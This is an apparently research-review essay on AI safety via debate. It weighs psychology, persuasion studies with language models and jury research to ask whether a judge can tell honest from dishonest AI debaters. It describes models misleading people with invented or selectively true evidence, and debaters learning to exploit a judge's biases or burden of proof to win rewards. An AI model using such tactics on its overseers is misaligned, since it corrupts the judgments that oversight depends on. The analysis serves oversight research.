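People keep listening to each other only if it usually benefits them. Some speakers gain by lying, so listeners have to be careful. Mercier and Sperber call this care epistemic vigilance. A listener can consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and check the message against what she already believes. But if she rejects everything that surprises her, she will miss useful truths.

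Reasons help with this problem. Suppose a stranger tells a driver that the bridge ahead is closed. She has no grounds to trust him, but he points out that no car has come from that direction for ten minutes. She has noticed the empty road herself and knows how busy it usually is, so rejecting his conclusion is now harder than accepting it. An argument like this can persuade a listener who doesn't trust the speaker, because it starts from things she already accepts. The judge of an AI debate is in the driver's position, because at least one of the debaters may be lying.

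### Biased speakers and stricter listeners

Someone who wants to persuade others has little use for arguments against their own view, so Mercier and Sperber expect people to look mostly for arguments that support it. This tendency is called confirmation bias. A listener who wants to be well informed has no such motive and should assess arguments more evenly.

Speakers can also be lazy, because a weak argument is often enough, and if it isn't, the listener will object and the speaker can try a better one. People gave superficial arguments and rarely anticipated objections when researchers asked them to explain, for example, why children fail at school. But the researchers never challenged these arguments, and in later studies people gave better arguments after debating a topic.

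People can look for flaws in a claim when they have a motive to. In one game, players must discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, knowing only that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Most try sets that fit their own guess, and fewer than one in ten can refute that guess even when told to try. More try to refute a guess that comes from someone else. In a version of the selection task, the rule was a stereotype about a group of people. More than half of participants chose the right cards when the stereotype was unflattering to their own group, compared with under 20% in every other condition.

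This explains why people who think on their own can become more certain without becoming more accurate. In an experiment with general-knowledge questions, participants who wrote reasons supporting their answers were as overconfident as those who wrote nothing, presumably because they would have thought of those reasons anyway. Participants who wrote reasons against their answers were much less overconfident. A group whose members all agree has a similar problem, since each member adds reasons that nobody tests.

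When people disagree, each can search hard for reasons on one side and leave the checking to the others. Mercier and Sperber call this a division of cognitive labour and think it is more efficient than having everyone examine every option. Their example is the Delphi method, a successful technique in which experts defend their own forecasts and criticise each other's. They add the condition that the people who disagree must have "a common interest in the truth".

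Debate between AI systems divides the work even more sharply than human discussion does, because the debaters only produce arguments and the judge only evaluates them. People in a discussion have to do both, and defending a view makes it harder to assess the alternatives fairly. So the theory gives no reason to worry that AI debaters are biased, as long as the judge isn't.

### What happens when people read one opposing argument

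Trouche and colleagues ran four experiments on how well people evaluate arguments. In the first, 42 students in Paris each answered three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After answering, each student read an argument that another student had given for the right or the wrong answer. The researchers chose arguments of similar length, with no phrases like "it's obvious" that might signal confidence.

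The second experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But if she is, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her, so the answer is yes. The researchers repeated this test in several forms:

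| Test | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and two similar problems | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 35 |
| Paul and Linda, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Paul and Linda, an argument for each answer | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 of 5 |
| Paul and Linda, opposing argument picked at random | 41 of 83 (49%) | 0 of 20 |
| Altered puzzle, where "cannot be determined" is right | not tested | 1 of 26 |

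The first row counts occasions and the others count people, because each student in the first row could appear more than once. In the second row, 62 of the 65 people who switched could then explain the right answer correctly, so they had understood the argument.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Unlike a judge who needs a debate, the people who answered correctly had already worked the problem out, and many had probably considered the tempting answer and rejected it.

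The altered puzzle is closer to the judge's position. It asked whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which depends on facts the puzzle doesn't give. The obvious answer, that there isn't enough information to tell, was now correct, so people could hold it without much thought, and all but one still rejected the argument for "yes". But that argument was left over from the original puzzle, so it didn't fit the new question and hadn't been designed to fool anyone.

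More than half of the people who were wrong also kept their answer after reading a correct argument against it. By the accuracy formula given earlier, a judge who accepted 45% of real flaws and no spurious objections would be right about 72% of the time, even if an opponent pointed out every flaw.

People's confidence in their wrong answer made little difference to whether they switched to the right one. In the main Paul and Linda test, 35% of those who gave the usual wrong answer said they were as confident in it as in the things they were most confident about. The more confident half switched slightly more often than the less confident half (42% against 36%), though the gap could be due to chance. Those who thought most highly of their own reasons switched more often than the rest (46% against 30%). Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument for the right answer was short enough to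 produce a sudden insight before people began to think of replies. If so, the result may not extend to long arguments, which give readers time to do so.

### What changes when people can talk

In the third experiment, students at the University of Neuchâtel discussed the Paul and Linda puzzle in groups of three to five. Before discussion, 22% had solved it, and afterwards 63% had. All eleven groups with a correct member reached the right answer, including five in which one person had to convince others who all agreed on the wrong one. In four of the eleven, the most confident member had been wrong.

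The researchers excluded a twelfth group, which contained a correct member but gave the wrong answer. Its members argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover widowers or people in civil unions. The point about wording was reasonable, and in a debate it could have let someone successfully defend a false answer.

The students then tried two new puzzles alone. The answer to one was "yes" and to the other "cannot be determined", so nobody could get both right by repeating an earlier answer. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both, compared with 3 of the other 32. Most of the students from successful groups had therefore learned how to solve such puzzles, rather than just accepting a confident classmate's answer.

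The fourth experiment repeated this with 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten or eleven. In one of their three problems, they had to work out how many books are on a shelf if one book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. The answer is 76, because adding the two numbers counts that book twice. On this problem and another, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member got the answer right. Children who had heard the right answer in their group did about as well on a new version of the problem as those who had heard the experimenter explain it.

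In the third problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many children said €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than he sold it for feels like a loss. Only 8 of the 13 groups with a correct member answered correctly, and the most confident members often prevailed even when they were wrong.

Trouche and colleagues think that some children could do the sum but couldn't explain why the other answer was wrong. An honest debater could have the same difficulty. A correct calculation may not convince a judge who still finds the false answer natural, so the debater also has to explain why that answer is tempting and where it goes wrong.

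### How a counter-intuitive answer spreads

For an argument to spread through a large population, the people it convinces must be able to convince others. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) tested this in twelve classes of 11 to 25 students, 226 in total. In half the classes, students could discuss the bat-and-ball and Paul and Linda problems with their neighbours. In the others, they could only look at their neighbours' answers.

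Right answers spread quickly in the classes that talked, even when only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 students had them at first. Seeing other people's answers helped students no more than thinking alone did. In one class that was allowed to talk, no one had the right answer when the discussion began, and the class never found it.

Claidière and colleagues also passed written arguments along chains of people. Someone who had started with the wrong answer read a correct argument, changed their mind and wrote their own argument, which went to the next set of readers. After eight generations the arguments were as convincing as at the start. But the researchers passed on only complete and correct arguments at each step, so the experiment shows that good arguments can survive retelling, not how often they would without this selection.

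Among people who started with the usual wrong answer, complete arguments changed the minds of 50%, and arguments that left out a step changed the minds of 22%. Of the 26 people who switched after an incomplete argument, 18 wrote a complete one, so readers did more than memorise what they had read. In further experiments, Claidière and colleagues tested whether a majority or an authority could also spread the correct answer, and concluded that conformity didn't help and that authority made little difference.

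These results suggest that an easy way to check a judge is to ask for the winning argument in the judge's own words. A judge who can't supply the missing steps may have relied on the debater's style or apparent authority instead. The check would not catch a judge who understood a false argument but missed its flaw.

### When the listener already has an opinion

The best-known objection to the theory is that people are also biased when they evaluate arguments. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost the same methods but reached opposite conclusions, and participants consistently rated the one they disagreed with as much worse. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. Edwards (1996) calls it the "prior belief effect" and notes that people on opposite sides may read the same evidence and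 end up no closer, or even further apart.

Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants already had an opinion, so they were producing arguments for it rather than evaluating the studies. People spend longer on arguments they disagree with, and use most of the extra time to look for counterarguments.

This reply is plausible, but it weakens the theory's prediction. If every biased evaluation counts as producing arguments, no experiment of this kind could show that evaluation itself is biased. The theory then predicts only that people judge arguments fairly when they have no side to defend, and many people who judge important questions do have a side.

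In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. The participants then rated the quality of one argument about each claim on a six-point scale. Some arguments gave good evidence, while others relied on a public figure's endorsement or included a statement that supported the opposite conclusion.

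Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority and 0.79 higher than inconsistent arguments. Moving from one end of the seven-point belief scale to the other changed the rating of an argument by about 1.95 points. Belief shifted the ratings of good and bad arguments by similar amounts, so people with strong opinions still distinguished good arguments from bad ones but rated arguments for their own side more highly.

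We can estimate when this bonus would make a reader prefer the worse argument. Each step from neutral towards believing a claim raised ratings of arguments for it by about 0.30 points and lowered ratings of arguments against it by about 0.35, a gap of 0.65 per step. Each step towards disbelief did the reverse. If a neutral reader would rate equally good arguments for both sides the same, a reader two steps from neutral would rate an inconsistent argument for their own side above a good opposing one, but would still rate an appeal to authority for their own side slightly below it. A reader at the end of the scale would rate the appeal to authority half a point above the good opposing argument.

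The last result is a concern for debate, because pointing out an opponent's contradictions is one of the honest debater's main tactics. But participants rated each argument separately, and nobody pointed out the contradictions to them. They were also rating quality, and people can be persuaded by an argument they dislike.

*How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne et al., 2026) found the same pattern outside American politics, among 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration.

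Some of this bias is reasonable. People who have good reason to think a conclusion is false should suspect the argument for it, just as a mathematician shown a short proof that 1 equals 2 looks for the division by zero. But scalable oversight is meant for questions where the judge's own opinion is unreliable.

### Problems with provable answers

Nearly all of this evidence that people evaluate arguments well comes from puzzles with demonstrable answers. Trouche and colleagues chose them as a limiting case in which arguments should matter most. They concluded that people can recognise a good argument and largely ignore confidence, which doesn't mean that people usually do.

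When listeners lack the necessary concepts, the better argument may support the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which groups of schoolchildren did worse after discussing a physics problem. Solving it required understanding the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed (how fast something turns), which the children had probably never learned. The wrong answer may have reflected a better grasp of the physics they did know. Trouche and colleagues reply that such cases are not evidence against people's ability to recognise good arguments, since the children could not have really understood the problem. That defends the theory, but a judge may face the same difficulty when AI debaters rely on concepts the judge doesn't have.

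Mercier and Sperber make a more modest claim about questions without provable answers. They expect good arguments to win, but accept that this is not always enough for the truth to win. They cite experiments in which people distinguished strong arguments from weak ones on such questions. In one, participants heard arguments for a new university final exam, and those the exam would affect were much more influenced by strong arguments than by weak ones. The weak arguments were plainly weak, though. One was a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students have to.

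A listener who can't follow the reasons may still defer to someone who can, but it is hard to argue them into it. Mercier et al. (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, ran a perceptual task in the United States and Japan. Most participants who got first-hand evidence that an expert was reliable adopted the expert's answer. Those who only read a description of the expert's competence deferred significantly less. An honest debater whose case depends on having been right about the subject before would do better to show the judge its record than to describe it.

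### Whether reasoning evolved for argument

Psychologists more commonly think that reasoning evolved to help individuals think, by correcting their intuitions or preparing them for new situations. Mercier and Sperber object that reasoning often rationalises intuitions instead of correcting them. They admit that there can hardly be archaeological evidence of early humans arguing, and that their theory could look like a "just so story", an evolutionary explanation invented to fit the facts. They answer that experiments could refute its predictions. But they grant that other theories make most of the same predictions, so the experiments support the pattern of biased production and stricter evaluation of arguments much better than they support any account of how it evolved.

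In a commentary printed with Mercier and Sperber's article, Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall agreed that human thought serves social purposes, but they emphasised gathering and sharing accurate knowledge within a culture rather than argument.

For debates with human judges, it hardly matters which account of how reasoning evolved is right, because researchers can measure how people evaluate arguments today. It matters more when the judge is a language model. Models did not evolve under pressure to protect themselves from liars, so an evolutionary explanation of human vigilance gives no reason to expect it in them. A model might learn vigilance from human writing, or from training, but it might equally learn people's willingness to overlook contradictions.

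### From conversation to a silent judge

The people in these experiments had similar abilities, and those in groups could reply to each other and wanted the right answer. A judge who silently reads a debate between two stronger, partisan systems has none of these advantages, so applying the theory to that judge requires several further assumptions.

The judge must have no side to defend. Developers can partly ensure this by choosing judges without strong opinions on the question, or by asking about a narrow point on which few people have opinions. Someone who would be embarrassed or lose money if one answer won is a bad choice of judge, even if they are an expert.

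The debaters must also be able to connect their arguments to things the judge already accepts, as the stranger did with the empty road. A weaker judge accepts fewer relevant things, so the honest debater needs more steps and may run out of space before completing them. In Claidière and colleagues' experiment, leaving out one step of a very short argument reduced its effect by more than half.

Allowing the judge to interrupt would bring debate closer to the conditions in which people evaluate arguments well, though it would take more of the judge's time. In experiments by Trouche and colleagues, people who read an argument silently accepted the right answer 39% to 49% of the time, while groups of adults with a correct member almost always accepted it. The researchers suggest that discussion helps because people can raise objections and hear the argument rephrased. A silent judge depends on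 the opponent to raise objections, but an opponent defending a false answer benefits if the judge stays confused.

The hardest condition to meet is that the judge must remain strict even when arguments for false answers are well made. If Mercier and Sperber are right that people are lazy when producing their own arguments, the arguments for false answers in these experiments were first attempts that nobody had challenged. Training by debate challenges both sides thousands of times, which can improve the arguments for false answers as well as true ones.

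A good test of this would adapt Trouche and colleagues' first experiment. Researchers could ask people questions they can only partly answer, show each person the best argument an AI system can produce against their answer, and count how many switch in each direction. For debate to work, the share who switch from wrong to right must stay well above the share who switch from right to wrong as the AI systems improve.

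## Persuasion that works for true and false claims alike

An argument may persuade a judge by exposing a real flaw, or for reasons unrelated to truth, such as its length or confident tone. Debate can tolerate a lot of this second kind of persuasion if it helps true and false answers equally often, but much less if it usually helps false ones.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time on every question and makes each mistake by accident, say by misreading a line. A majority vote among 101 such judges would be right about 98% of the time, because few of them would have the same accident on the same question.

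Now suppose that half of the questions are straightforward, and judges get those right 90% of the time. On the other half, the false answer sounds better, and judges are right only 30% of the time. Their average is still 60%. But a majority vote of 101 judges will get nearly all of the straightforward questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy will be about 50%, which is worse than a single judge's. Repetition doesn't average out systematic errors like these, which recur in the same direction. Panels of judges help with them only if the members have different biases.

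Training combines the results of many debates. If the judge's mistakes are random and honest answers have a 60% chance of winning each debate, they will almost certainly win between 550 and 650 debates out of 1,000, which is a clear signal in favour of honesty. But if judges consistently prefer the false answer on some topic, the signal will favour the false answer just as clearly. Developers can't rely on agreement between judges to detect this problem, because judges who share a bias will agree with each other.

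### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiment on persuasion by AI found that it can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something else. Among 2,044 believers, the conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average. The effect appeared even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs and was still present two months later.

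In 2026 *Science* issued a warning about the article, which Phelan summarised in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Correcting the data reduced the number of believers from 2,190 to 2,044 but did not change the main result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also said that he and his students had reproduced that result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

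Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. So the model was using true statements to argue for a conclusion that was usually true. That is good news for anyone who wants to correct false beliefs, but it can't show whether truth was what persuaded people.

Follow-up experiments ruled out some other explanations. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found in an experiment with 955 people that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a person, so the effect doesn't depend on deference to a machine. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them.

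In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied days-old conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. After a five-turn conversation with a language model, believers' confidence in these theories was 0.38 standard deviations lower than that of people who had read a fact sheet or discussed something unrelated.

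Researchers now think AI systems persuade mainly by fluently supplying a lot of relevant evidence. But a listener usually can't check that evidence during a conversation, so invented evidence might work just as well.

### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking software rated about 90% of the theories false. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The three newer models at the bottom had explicit permission to invent evidence.

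| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Claims rated false when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the top two rows, the differences between the two directions are small enough to be due to chance. Participants in the first experiment also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and as containing more new information. Costello and colleagues suggest that claims that violate expectations may seem more informative.

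Truth did have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. In the first experiment, the model moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more when it argued against a false claim, compared with 7% when it argued for one. This advantage may not help much in a debate, though, because a small shift is enough to decide the verdict of a judge who starts near 50 and has to name a winner.

The fifth model in the study, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. When the researchers told it to argue for one, it usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

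Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information had a similar but weaker effect. It reduced the model's success at promoting theories by about two-thirds and hardly affected its success at debunking them. Part of this large apparent advantage for truth came from the model changing sides. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. A debater rewarded only for winning would have no reason to change sides. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would argue whichever side it was assigned, promoting a theory was about 3 points less effective than debunking one, and the margin of error around that difference nearly included zero.

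Even a rule that removed most false statements would leave a lot of misleading persuasion. Someone arguing that the first moon landing was faked can truthfully say that NASA erased the original tapes, while omitting that copies of the broadcast survive. In the three experiments with GPT-4o, Costello and colleagues found that most of the model's claims supporting the conspiracy theories were accurate, and that even the most accurate quarter of those conversations raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The liar in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment also had to mislead by choosing what to reveal.

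People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguing against the theory cut the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by 9 points at most, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that people worry about their reputation when they share something that may be false. A judge who has to sign and defend a verdict might take more care for the same reason, but the experiment didn't test this, since participants wrote posts and did not judge a dispute.

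### More claims and less accuracy

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. They then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group on a 100-point scale. An AI system rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

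The models were most persuasive when they offered a lot of information. Each followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

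However, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In another test, two open models wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate.

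Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making so many claims than the cause of the persuasion. When they told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive, though this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. They also found no sign, across all their conditions, that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Training models to imitate conversations that had worked well before made them 4.9 points more accurate and no less persuasive, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

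If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims, debate offers some protection, because its rules can limit how much each side says. The most persuasive combination of model and method that Hackenburg and colleagues identified made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate. The average condition made between five and six, about one of them inaccurate. An opponent would therefore have more inaccurate claims to attack, and under Irving and colleagues' strict rules, exposing one would be enough to win. Under looser rules, a judge could disregard every inaccurate claim and still have about fifteen accurate ones supporting the same side.

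Nobody argued the other side in any of these conversations, a setup that AI debate research calls consultancy. They therefore measured how persuasive a claim is, not how defensible it is. The conspiracy experiments show that people accept false claims about as readily as true ones when they hear only one side. They don't show whether this would still happen if a capable opponent could question the evidence. The political experiments leave more unresolved, because most of the opinions had no right answer and only the supporting claims could be true or false.

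### Judges who know what the AI thinks

People who oversee AI systems usually know which answer the system gave, and they may know that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied the effect of this knowledge in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants said how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants also got a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

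Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done about as well by always agreeing with it. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases.

Many of them explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. A failed search is reasonable evidence only if the searcher would probably have found a mistake had there been one. For each question GPT-4 got wrong, the researchers asked an expert which items on its list would help a non-expert find the mistake. On average, the experts thought 39% would. An opposing debater could do better, since it would know more than the judge and gain by finding the mistake.

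This problem differs from the one in the death penalty experiment, where people defended opinions they already held. Few people have strong feelings about Lojban, so the participants got their opinion from the system they were supposed to be checking. Everyone who saw the same wrong answer was pushed the same way, which made the error systematic. Developers could avoid some of this by not telling the judge of a debate which answer the model favours, but that won't work when the judge can guess, for example when the question is whether a model is safe.

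Recchia and colleagues also urge caution about good results such as those from an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the conversations about factual knowledge and found that people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants simply gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't.

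With this simple rule, a person who knows 40% of the answers and has a model that gets 75% of the others right will be right 85% of the time, without ever catching the model in a mistake. On questions where the person knows none of the answers, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for, their accuracy falls to the model's 75%.

### Whether an opponent can expose rhetoric

Supporters of debate can reply that rhetoric works best on people who hear only one side. A judge impressed by twenty statistics may reconsider when an opponent shows that six of them are false.

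The conspiracy experiments give this reply some support. After the model argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Belief also ended below its starting point with standard GPT-4o. But an opponent in a debate can't count on a trusted researcher to announce that the other side was lying. The first model had no chance to answer the second, and the corrections came from the side that was usually right. A dishonest debater can also tell the judge that they have been misled, and the experiments didn't test how well people resist a false correction of a true argument.

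Hearing both sides is not always enough for people to judge correctly. Recchia and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 192 people answered hard questions with help from an older model, GPT-3.5. Half of them also read a short AI-written argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone, so the arguments gave no clear benefit. But neither argument included a reply to the other, so the pilot didn't test rebuttal. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Rhetorical style moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, though the other side's speeches weren't adjusted in response.

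Exposing rhetoric also uses up turns, as answering Bob's point about the freezer did. The judge may remember a misleading statistic better than the explanation of why it is misleading.

Even if opponents can't reliably expose rhetoric, they can use it themselves. Suppose the true answer wins 60% of debates when both sides are equally good at rhetoric, and being better at it multiplies a side's odds of winning by six. The true answer then wins 90% of debates when its defender is better at rhetoric and 20% when the opponent is. If each is equally likely to be better, it wins 55% overall. Rhetoric has halved the true answer's advantage over chance, but 55% is still enough to favour honesty over thousands of debates.

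In this example, truth loses its advantage if the false side is the better speaker in more than about 57% of debates. Using two copies of one model gives both sides the same ability, but a debater defending a false answer may still be able to choose surprising claims that an honest one can't make. Participants in the conspiracy experiments gave higher ratings to the arguments for the theories, most of which were false. However, Carro and colleagues found that models tend to argue better for what they already believe, which may favor the true side. Training could change this balance if debaters learn which rhetoric a particular judge falls for.

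## Juries, courts and deliberating groups

In a trial, as in an AI debate, two sides argue before people who know less about the case than they do, and usually neither side can prove its answer. Psychologists have studied juries since the 1950s, often using mock juries, in which volunteers hear a simulated case and deliberate. The main gap in this evidence is that nobody knows the right verdict in most real trials, so jury studies mostly show which side wins and only sometimes whether it should have won.

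### How often the first vote decides the verdict

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and worked out how each jury had split on its first ballot. The side with the majority on that ballot won more than 90% of the time. In *Jury Decision Making* (2001), Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries and found that the figure was repeatedly about 90% in later research.

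They also pooled the results of many studies, mostly of mock juries, by how the jury was split at the start. For juries of six, the results were:

| Jurors for conviction at the start | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 of 6 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 of 6 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2 of 6 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1 of 6 | 1% | 92% | 7% |

Lone jurors almost never won the others over. Of the 164 juries split five to one for conviction, 5 acquitted. Of the 193 split five to one for acquittal, 1 convicted. So unless lone jurors are nearly always wrong, juries don't follow the "truth wins" rule, under which one correct member is enough for the group to reach the right answer.

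Jurors may still be responding to arguments when the initial majority prevails. The evidence may have produced that majority, and a larger faction has more people to think of arguments. An experiment by Stasser and colleagues (1984), which Devine and colleagues describe, separated the number of people from the number of arguments. In some juries with a two-thirds majority, two members of the majority argued for the other side. Jurors then changed their minds in line with the number of arguments for each verdict, rather than the number of people who had initially favoured it. AI debate gives both sides equal space, so it should remove much of the advantage that a larger faction gets from producing more arguments.

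Some of the majority's influence is social pressure, though. When mock juries considered three charges in turn, what jurors said in discussion mattered most for the first charge, and faction size probably mattered more for the others. Voting order can matter too. In evenly split juries that voted early, jurors who favoured acquittal were five times as likely to switch if they voted fourth, after three votes for conviction, as when everyone voted at once. A panel of judges in an AI debate can avoid this by voting simultaneously and in secret.

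### Who has to prove the case

In the table, majorities for acquittal got their verdict more often than equally large majorities for conviction, a pattern psychologists call the leniency effect. When four of six jurors favored conviction, the jury convicted 45% of the time, but when four of six favored acquittal, it acquitted 79% of the time. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric Influence in Mock Jury Deliberation*, found the same pattern across 12 earlier studies, where two-thirds majorities got their verdict 67% of the time for conviction and 94% for acquittal.

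MacCoun and Kerr gave mock juries instructions with different standards of proof. Evenly split juries leaned towards acquittal when they had to be sure of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but not when they only had to decide which side the balance of evidence favoured. This suggests that the lean comes from the standard of proof, rather than from better arguments for acquittal or sympathy for defendants.

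It is easy to see why. Suppose a juror thinks that convicting an innocent person is *k* times as bad as freeing a guilty one. She should convict only if the probability of guilt is above

*k* / (*k* + 1).

If convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 50% confidence in guilt. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. A juror who is 75% sure of guilt will convict under the first standard and acquit under the second, on the same arguments. The standard also affects the discussion, because someone arguing for conviction has to answer every doubt, while a single unanswered doubt is enough for acquittal.

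It is less clear how lenient real juries are. Kalven and Zeisel also asked trial judges how they would have ruled in about 3,500 cases. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them, the jury was more lenient in 19%, and it was harsher in 3%. But five of their ten evenly split juries convicted, which shows no lean either way, and in a later field study 17 of 24 evenly split juries convicted. Kerr and MacCoun defended their result against such field studies in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?* (2012), arguing that the way those studies coded their cases may have introduced a bias.

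The burden of proof can also decide which side of an AI debate is easier to defend. If the reviewer at the online shop rejects the new payment code whenever she is unsure, Bob only has to make her unsure, and he can often do that even when the code is safe. Her rule may still be sensible, since a bad change to the payment code could do far more harm than a delay.

It becomes a problem if the developers also use her verdicts for training. A model that can choose its answer will learn to call code unsafe whenever it expects the judge to be in doubt. The developers could avoid this by applying a strict standard when deciding whether to accept the code, but rewarding whichever debater has the stronger arguments on balance.

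Kalven and Zeisel suggested that jurors mostly follow the evidence when it is clear, and that other influences matter when it isn't. Devine and colleagues found a good deal of support for this. Pretrial publicity, for example, had little effect on verdicts when the evidence was very weak or very strong, and the most effect in between. Racial disparities in death sentences were also concentrated in cases of middling seriousness. Scalable oversight is meant for questions that judges find hard, where their biases are likely to do the most damage.

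Telling jurors to ignore something rarely works, according to the same review, so telling a debate judge to disregard rhetoric may not work either. Jurors were fairly good at reviewing the facts of a case and catching each other's factual mistakes, but they often seriously misunderstood the law. This is some reason to ask debate judges narrow factual questions and to keep the debate rules simple.

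### What groups leave out

Discussion can fail even when nobody is biased. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose one of three candidates for student president. One candidate was the best choice given all the information. When every member had read all of it, 83% of the groups chose him. That fell to 18% when the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only some of his good points, although the members could have pieced together the full information by talking. Psychologists call this division of information a hidden profile.

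Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact that only one knows, 30% of the time. People may also have settled on a candidate before they start talking, and then see little reason to mention facts in favour of another.

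Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies, with more than 3,000 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups did better when they discussed more of the unshared facts.

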